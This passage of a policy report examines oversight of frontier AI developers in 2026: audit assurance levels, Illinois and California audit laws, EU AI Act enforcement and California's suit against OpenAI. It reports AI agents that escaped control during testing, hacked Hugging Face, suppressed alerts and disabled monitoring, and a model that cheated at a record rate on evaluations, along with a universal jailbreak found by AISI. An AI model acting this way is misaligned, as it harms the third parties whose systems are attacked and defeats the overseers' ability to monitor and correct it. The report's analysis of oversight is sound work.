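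The sums in this plan now look small next to Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture, which averages at least $200 million a year. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis for contributions than capital spending, because a developer that rents its computing power may report little capital spending.

A pooled fund also doesn't remove the interests that developers share. If five developers finance it equally, none of them can punish an evaluator alone, but all five might prefer evaluators who rarely delay a release. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should provide the initial funding and bring in the founding members. The fund's board would need a majority from outside the industry for its choice of evaluators to be credible.

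A levy keeps developers from withdrawing their money. The American board that oversees financial auditors, for example, gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on listed companies. But if the developer still chose the evaluator and the levy paid for the work, lenient evaluators would still get more of it.

Government funding would suit work that nobody else will pay for, such as repeating earlier tests. The troubles of the American testing institute show the risk of relying entirely on government money. An evaluator with several funders can more easily risk offending one of them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that no evaluator should depend mainly on one funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

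Waiting periods are easier to impose on people who move from developers to evaluators than on people who move the other way. An evaluator who has just left OpenAI can work on other companies for a year or two with little disruption. Stopping evaluators from joining developers is harder because there are so few developers. A one-year ban on joining a company after evaluating it would have kept METR's staff out of four of the largest developers following the *Frontier Risk Report*. Some good researchers would avoid evaluation work under such a ban. A narrower rule could require staff to report any job discussions at once and leave the evaluation, with a longer wait only for those who lead it. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that people who come from AI companies often hold shares they can't yet sell, and a waiting period doesn't resolve that conflict of interest unless it lasts until they can sell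 them.

Changing who pays would also leave developers in control of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that both sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict them once the findings become awkward. This would protect the current review, but the developer could still decline to invite the evaluator back. Even if a fund assigned METR to a developer at random and paid all of METR's costs, the developer could refuse to let it in.

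Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that submitted no audit, or cut off its water and electricity, but about 30% of the factories in the experiment filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, and others risked the penalty.

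## Formal audits: assurance levels and the laws that require them

An AI audit is harder to interpret than the audits in Gujarat, where auditors knew what to measure and readers knew roughly what a reading meant. Two firms could both report finding nothing seriously wrong at a developer, even if one spent three weeks sending prompts to a single model and the other spent a year with access to every record. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell such audits apart.

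Assurance levels come from other kinds of auditing. An accountant who gives "limited" assurance asks questions, compares figures and reports that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. To give "reasonable" assurance, the accountant also tests the underlying records, and can then say that the accounts are right in all important respects.

An assurance level describes how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could find, with great confidence, that a developer's safeguards are poor, so advertising the audit without its result would tell customers very little about those safeguards.

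### The four levels

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors query several versions of the model through the developer's interface, read its chain of thought and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also see an organisation chart and written statements about how the company trained the model, which they mostly accept without checking. They could discover that the model writes working exploit code or that the company's documents contradict its policy, but they would not discover a second, more dangerous model that nobody had mentioned. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, though they concede that some professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

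An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices and one or more of its systems. The auditors get partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training logs and data, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and information about past incidents. They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. The main change from AAL-1 is that they rely mostly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun some of the developer's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare the written release procedure with what staff actually did. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a determined cover-up or a problem in a part of the company they didn't sample.

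At AAL-3 the auditors stay for years and may examine any model, process or decision. They see training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as the company decides on them, and they check records of computing power for undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the developer pays for the audit. Such an audit would catch most concealment, but it could still miss deception if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

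At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer is trying to cheat. Several teams work separately, inspect buildings at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" because its intended uses include checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

Nearly 50 people wrote the paper, including some at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to get much of the work it recommends. That is a reason for caution about its argument that the world needs many more audits. It matters less for the assurance levels, because the paper lists what each one would fail to detect.

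### Auditing a company instead of a model

An audit can be right about everything the auditors examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it:

- The auditors examine a well-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The developer changes the software around the model after the audit, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
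- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation carries it out in small steps as an agent.
- The company guards its public product well but leaves the model's weights exposed to thieves.

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach were copies of a riskier research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so even a perfect audit of its products would have missed them. AAL-2 auditors might have heard about the message board from staff or incident records, but only if they had sampled the right team. AAL-3 auditors would have been following OpenAI's decisions as it made them, including the decision to restart the hacking tests on 7 July. AAL-3 is therefore the lowest level with a good chance of catching the problem in time, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level, and it would not give auditors the power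 to stop a test.

A single audit can also go out of date. The paper suggests examining slow-changing things, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring model behaviour automatically. An audit's conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change, so a developer that replaced its main model in March could not still cite a January audit of the old one.

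### Why the proposal starts at the bottom

The paper recommends that all frontier AI receive at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading companies move up to AAL-2 soon. A leading company could mean any company that, within the past year, had a system no more than three months behind the best.

The case for AAL-1 is mostly practical. Auditors can do it now, it costs the least, and it gives better evidence than a developer's assessment of itself. AAL-2 suits the leading developers because an error in auditing them could do more harm, which justifies a more expensive audit. A company's internal use of its models also matters more when the models are more capable, and AAL-1 provides almost no information about that use. The paper doesn't try to settle which level every developer needs.

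AAL-1 is a reasonable starting point, but audits should eventually go further. At this level, auditors would know little about the company beyond the system they examine, and would rely on the company's own statements for much of the rest. If legislators or customers came to treat an AAL-1 audit as proof of safety, it could encourage developers to drop precautions that had reduced risk more than the audit does.

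Money is not the main obstacle to reaching higher assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. The AAL-1 estimate may already be too low, since METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing on one incident. But even $5 million a year is only 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

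The harder problems are technical. To rule out secret training runs, an auditor has to account for a developer's computing power, and nobody can yet do this reliably at the scale of a frontier company. AAL-3 also calls for cryptographically verifiable records of how the company trained a model, and AAL-4 calls for hardware that can prove what it has been running. Auditors would need access to the weights without creating a new way to steal them. One approach is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip where the developer and the auditor can each run their work without exposing it to the other. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

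AAL-3 also faces organisational problems, because it needs several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and a source of payment other than the developer. In January 2026 the authors expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-2 now looks optimistic, since its auditors are supposed to be accredited and frontier AI has no established accreditation programme.

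### What an audit must add to access

The promises made in September 2026 were mostly about access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluation results are useful. An evaluator can read thousands of documents without learning whether the developer's safety claims are true. To get evidence about a claim, the evaluator has to use that access to run a check that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false.

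What an audit finds can depend on who chooses the sample. Suppose 10 of a developer's last 200 release decisions broke its own rules. An auditor who draws 30 of the 200 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the developer picks the 30, the auditor may find none, however carefully they read. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had this problem with the first transcripts OpenAI selected for them.

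An auditor also needs a standard to judge against and a way to report what they couldn't examine. If a company doesn't provide enough evidence, a financial auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors likewise to draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Transluce and Apollo may disclose many such refusals at OpenAI, which is useful, but readers then have to decide for themselves how much a refusal should count against the company.

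The embedded pilots can't yet be confidently assigned a level, because the levels grade audits that reach conclusions and the pilots are mainly arrangements for access. Transluce's six-week pilot is too short for AAL-2. Apollo's looks more like AAL-2, with four months and access to code, checkpoints and training data, but OpenAI picks the staff Apollo can speak to. METR's access at Anthropic may also be enough for AAL-2, depending on how long METR stays and whether it judges the company against a standard or just reports what it sees. None of the three reaches AAL-3, because the developers keep some material off limits.

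### What the laws and the accord require

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. California followed on 9 September with SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Companies can also voluntarily sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

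| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Auditors that want the state to designate them | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with California law | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The six companies that signed |
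| Who audits | An independent third party that the developer hires | A designated verifier, if a developer chooses to hire one | A registered auditor | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | An external auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
| Standard | The act's requirements for the developer's safety framework | Criteria for verifiers, which the state must write | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The code's rules for evaluating models | None with legal force |
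| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | EU duties began on 2 August 2025 | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| What is published | Audit results, under the act's rules | The state's criteria for verifiers | Details of auditors; the audit report goes to the developer | Summaries of risk reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not reported |
| After a bad finding | Possible fines if the developer broke the act | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit | The auditor describes possible fixes to the developer | The developer must take it into account when deciding whether to proceed | No legal penalty |

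Illinois requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework has to cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models. The yearly audit checks compliance with these requirements. Covering internal use is an advance on testing finished products, since the Hugging Face breach began in internal use.

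Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor could truthfully report that a company has followed a framework full of low standards. To find out whether staff followed the framework, the auditor would need something close to AAL-2, because AAL-1 mainly compares a policy with other documents. A yearly audit is also slow for companies that release several models a year.

The law sets specific criteria for the auditor's independence, including on financial ties, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, and private citizens can't sue under it, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level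 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Developers will probably worry more about the embarrassment of a bad published audit than about the fine.

AB 1405 is much stricter about auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the act bars individual auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with the company while they take part in its audit. Firms also can't assign anyone who worked for the company on the matters under audit within the previous 12 months. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to leave a covered audit, although METR's study of research speed might not have counted as one. The act also bars auditors from checking their own work, and from auditing a company if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, a condition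 Accenture would have trouble meeting at Anthropic.

Earlier drafts of the legislation barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit is done.

A registered auditor must also list what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. Audits need this kind of disclosure, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so a regulator or court might obtain them later. If the auditor breaks the rules, California can remove them from its register, but the law has no corresponding penalty for a developer that ignores the findings.

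The two states therefore each have half of an audit system. Illinois requires the audit and its publication, while California has more detailed rules for auditors. But the dates don't fit together well, because Illinois's first audits can begin on the day California's criteria for verifiers are due, a year before California's register opens.

The European code goes further than the American rules in tying evaluations to a developer's decisions. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for serious risks and give them adequate access and time. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if the developer itself judges the risks acceptable, though the EU's AI Office can question that judgement. It may skip outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for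 the extra uncertainty. That exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, but a developer may also find nobody willing because it offers poor terms. Meta declined to sign the code.

The White House accord sets the earliest deadline for an auditor but has the weakest backing. It accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could comply by hiring someone to measure a model without judging the company against any standard. The signatories aim to have a board committee review their compliance a month later, which gives directors a chance to notice superficial work.

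### Licensed verifiers and easy approvals

SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. The attraction is that officials can set the conditions for a licence without designing every test. The verifiers compete to find better methods, which they can update faster than an agency can rewrite its rules.

The first versions of the bill offered developers a large reward for taking part. Under the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model had been certified by a verifier would have had a legal defence if the model injured somebody. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators then dropped both. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but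 not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and no developer has to hire a verifier.

The change left developers with much less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also much less reason to get certified at all. Rewarding verification makes it popular but gives developers a reason to prefer lenient verifiers. Without a reward or a legal duty, the companies that most need checking can choose not to be verified.

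A developer that can shop around for verifiers may get a dangerous model approved even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of three verifiers would catch a dangerous model 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that uses only one has a 40% chance of getting a dangerous model approved. If it can use all three and publish only the best result, the chance rises to about 78% (1 − 0.6³). In practice, verifiers would often notice the same problems, so the true figure would be lower. The state could prevent this by making developers register each verification before it starts, so that any failed attempt would be on the public record, but SB 813 doesn't require this.

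Supporters of a larger market can reply that verifiers need good reputations to win business. That encourages strictness only if customers want a strict verifier, and in Gujarat the customers were the factories, which preferred a lenient one. Verifiers would have more reason to be strict if insurers or government buyers chose which ones to trust. Brundage and colleagues want insurers and government buyers to create demand for audits, along with a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

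California has part of such a body. Its Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records. But a verifier's annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, not how many developers it approved or what it found. If a verifier approved every developer, officials couldn't tell from those reports and would probably learn of it from a complaint or after an accident. Verifiers may also accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result, so a lenient one could still earn more by attracting repeat business.

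### A company's own auditors

Many large companies also have internal auditors, employees who check whether other employees follow the rules and who usually report to the board. Brundage and colleagues rightly don't consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders, but internal auditors can find things that outside auditors miss.

In 2002, internal auditors at the telecommunications company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, discovered that executives had hidden $3.8 billion of ordinary costs by recording them as investments. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, had missed it. The chief financial officer, who had directed the fraud, asked Cooper to postpone her audit, but she went to the head of the board's audit committee instead. The company soon dismissed the chief financial officer and disclosed the fraud.

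Internal auditors at an AI developer could review incident records all year without negotiating access or exposing secrets. Before the Hugging Face breach, someone with a duty to compare reports from different teams at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs. But they would have had only two days after the last sign before OpenAI restarted its tests, and internal audits usually look back over months. That person could also have kept records that an outside auditor needs for AAL-2, such as who approved each release and why.

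Internal auditors alone can't give the public much confidence. The company sets their pay, decides whether to promote them and normally keeps their reports private. WorldCom's fraud had run for more than a year before Cooper's team uncovered it, and she needed directors who were willing to act. If an AI developer's directors weren't willing to act, an internal auditor there would have to consider going to the authorities. From 1 January 2027, Illinois's act will protect employees who report violations in good faith.

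## Regulators and courts that can compel evidence

When an employee reports a concern to the authorities, the authorities need a way to make the company answer. In late 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information, and the state of California sued OpenAI. Neither the Commission nor California had to agree terms with the companies first or depend on being invited back.

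### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, hacking and biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can take four steps:

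1. It can request documents and information. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or the Commission's panel of scientific experts warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.
3. It can require the provider to correct a failing, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
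4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is also grounds for a fine.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. These powers go well beyond those of an invited evaluator, but the act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

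### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked developers about security, monitoring and the external evaluation of their models. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

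OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about that summer's hacks. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

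Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources in early December who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had fined nobody and announced no model evaluation of its own.

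Four months is quick for the Commission. It opened investigations into Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, in March 2024. It fined the company €890 million in July 2026, and Google changed how it displays search results that September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission can therefore make a very large company change its behaviour, but in that case it took about two and a half years, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models.

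### Whether the act covers testing

The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents it is asking about. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Some lawyers therefore think the act doesn't apply.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the rules differently, saying the Commission would not apply them during testing but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this view, the Commission could punish an escape but could not inspect the test environment beforehand, when an inspection would be most useful.

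Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The sources' theory is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, than to the research model behind most of the attacking agents, which OpenAI never meant to release. If either company contests a fine, the EU's courts will have to decide, which could add years.

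The Commission doesn't depend on developers for access, but it faces political pressure. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could worsen relations. If the Commission wanted a trade agreement, it might delay a case its technical staff considered strong.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

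International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

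According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. The complaint also says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. It cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

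OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. It pointed to the reports it had published, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. It also said it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

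California wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counts misleading statements separately. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted each misleading communication as a violation.

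### What a court can obtain

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened. In discovery, each side can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath.

This could fill the largest gap in the outside investigation of the breach. OpenAI's terms kept METR's and Redwood's investigators from examining how well the company's safeguards and response worked. California's lawyers can ask who knew about the agents' message board in May, who approved the restart of the hacking tests on 7 July, and what those people wrote to each other at the time. They can also question former employees, including the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. A confidentiality agreement generally wouldn't excuse them from testifying.

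Evaluators inside OpenAI get a different kind of evidence because they can work with the models directly. They can run an experiment on a current model and revise the experiment the next day if the result is unclear. A court could order similar access, but California would first have to argue for it, and OpenAI could object to each request.

So far, OpenAI seems to have given more evidence to the outside investigators it invited than to the state. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Bonta says in his complaint that his subpoenas produced public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. A company has more reason to be frank with an evaluator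 whose report might reassure the public than with a lawyer who might sue it, so a subpoena is more useful than an invitation only if a judge enforces it.

Even if a court compels evidence, the public may not see it. OpenAI can withhold its lawyers' advice and ask the judge to keep trade secrets sealed. Myrow points out that a settlement before trial would also limit what becomes public. Bonta could reduce this problem by making publication of the main records a condition of any settlement.

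The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is also investigating the whole industry. It can demand documents and testimony from OpenAI's competitors as well as from OpenAI, which would help show whether OpenAI was unusually careless or had a problem common in the industry. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

### Government testing by agreement

Britain's AISI is a government body, but it tests models on terms closer to METR's than to the Commission's. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed that its official status adds little when a company is ready to release a model.

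AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model publicly and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats those safeguards across many kinds of request.

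OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. AISI couldn't properly test that version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the repaired safeguards might work, but objected that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI.

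The test was still worth doing, because AISI found a weakness, told the public about it and apparently got OpenAI to change the product, which is more than many outside tests achieve. Confirming the fix might have taken only a few more days, but neither AISI nor its American counterpart, CAISI, had the power to demand the extra time.

Voluntary testing has some advantages over regulation. A developer can show a voluntary tester an unfinished model without handing evidence to an agency that might fine it. AISI has also built unusual expertise. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, far more than CAISI gets.

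Developers may offer voluntary testing as a substitute for legal duties. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode alleged that OpenAI had asked California's governor to weaken SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, by exempting companies that work with the federal government on evaluations. OpenAI's strategy chief replied that the company had not opposed the law and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). If Calvin is right, this is some evidence that evaluations crowd out regulation, although California passed SB 53 anyway.

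### Incident reports

Regulators can only ask about incidents they know of. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the Commission at once, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

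SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what went wrong in 2026. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The case of the OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring might qualify, but OpenAI would be the first to judge that and would have a reason to decide that it didn't. The European code is better because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

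A reporting deadline also starts only when the developer notices the incident. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's staff had treated some of the earlier signs as ordinary security faults. A duty to report would not have made them recognise what those signs meant.

Broader reporting would still help establish how often such incidents happen, which the investigation of a single breach can't do. The figure of 80 incidents is a start, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how hard it looked for incidents. If developers counted escapes and near misses in the same way, a regulator could see which company had the most relative to how much it tested, and whether the rate was rising. The public would learn less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides only for anonymised yearly summaries.

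### Employees who disclose risks

Employees can reveal an incident that their company has misjudged or hidden. SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who assess or manage the most serious risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. California's general labour law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

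SB 53's whistleblower rules don't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. An engineer who describes a worrying training run to METR has less protection than one who tells the Attorney General, even though METR is more likely to understand the problem. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to their dealings with outside safety organisations, so this gap matters in practice. Legislators could close it by protecting conversations with evaluators the developer has already agreed to admit, as long as those evaluators are bound to keep trade secrets confidential.

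Protection is also slow. An employee usually has to lose the job before asking a court for help, and then show that the disclosure was the reason. A company that dismisses someone for mishandling confidential information may have a good case even if it was also glad to be rid of a critic. Many employees will reasonably decide not to take the risk.

### What each would need to be the main check

None of these mechanisms could yet serve as the main check on frontier developers. The Commission has the strongest powers, but in 2025 its AI Office had just over 125 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists, for all its work.

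| | Legal authority | Standard of conduct | Staff and budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A clear right to inspect testing and internal use, as well as models on the market | Firm limits in place of general duties and a voluntary code | Specialists who can examine several developers at once, and secure places to run their models | Action within days or weeks when a release or risky test is close |
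| State lawsuits and the FTC | Judges who enforce demands for evidence quickly | Rulings or statutes that say what counts as safe testing | Investigators who can read training records, and money for years of litigation | Temporary orders within weeks, because trials take years |
| AISI and CAISI | Power to demand a model and delay its release | An agreed level of risk at which to use that power | For CAISI, many times its present budget | Enough access to test the final safeguards |
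| Incident reporting | Penalties large enough to deter hiding an incident | A definition that covers escapes in which nobody is hurt | People to check the reports and investigate | Reports within days of discovery |
| Protection of employees | Cover for all staff, including when they talk to approved evaluators | Clear rules on what they may disclose and to whom | An office that can understand technical warnings | Help before the employee runs out of money |

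The European Commission is closest to meeting these conditions because it already has most of the legal authority. Hiring specialists will be hard, since developers compete for the same people and can pay much more. etailment reports that the Commission plans to build its own secure test environments, which would at least reduce its reliance on developers' equipment.

### Acting after the harm

Courts can help prevent future harm, although a common objection to relying on them is that they act only after somebody has been hurt. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and the case could take years, but a judge can order precautions against another attack. A claim of public nuisance suits a continuing danger, and the prospect of a suit may also make other developers more careful.

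The threat of liability is least effective at deterring the worst harms. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that it gives a company too little reason to take care if the company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a careless test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society but not for the developer. Compensation also couldn't help people killed in an engineered pandemic.

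The objection applies less to the Commission, which can demand information or evaluate a model before anything goes wrong. But it needs to know where to look, and the exemption for testing may prevent it from examining the settings where the problems of 2026 began.

### Regulators need evaluators too

Another objection is that a regulator would have to rely on evaluations itself, so replacing evaluations with a regulator would leave the same problem. This is largely right about validity, meaning whether the evaluations measure what they are supposed to. If the Commission had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it would have faced the same choice as METR about how to score the cheating, and its legal powers would not have helped it decide. It might have hired METR, since the act lets it appoint outside experts and there are few of them.

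A regulator would make evaluations more independent. It could choose the evaluator, set the questions and demand records that the developer wanted to withhold. These powers don't guarantee a good result. In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls every two years, but Facebook still hired the firm. The accountants PwC found that the controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that a researcher had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

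Courts also need a standard for judging a developer, and common industry practice may be a poor one. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI could argue that it was no worse than its rivals, a kind of defence American courts have rejected before. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a court held the tugboats' owners liable for not equipping the tugs with working radios, though few tugs had them at the time. To decide which precautions OpenAI should have taken in July 2026, a judge would need evidence from people who test and contain AI agents.

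External evaluations can have consequences in court that they lack on their own. California has to show that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, and it can point to METR's earlier report that Sol cheated at a record rate. OpenAI can reply that nobody had predicted hundreds of agents attacking together, but it can't easily claim that it had no warning.

Developers could also become more guarded. If a critical report can become evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will want fewer evaluators and more redactions. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to give it the unredacted reports, so that they gain less by keeping findings from the public. The Commission can already request information about external evaluations, and did so in its first requests.

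## Requiring developers to show safety before they proceed

Even a regulator with the European Commission's powers has to find a reason to intervene, and the developer can continue until it does. If a test is inconclusive, as METR's was for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer can still release the model. Several proposals would reverse this by requiring a developer to stop until it has shown that continuing is safe. They differ mainly in who would decide whether the developer has shown this.

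### OpenAI's safety cases

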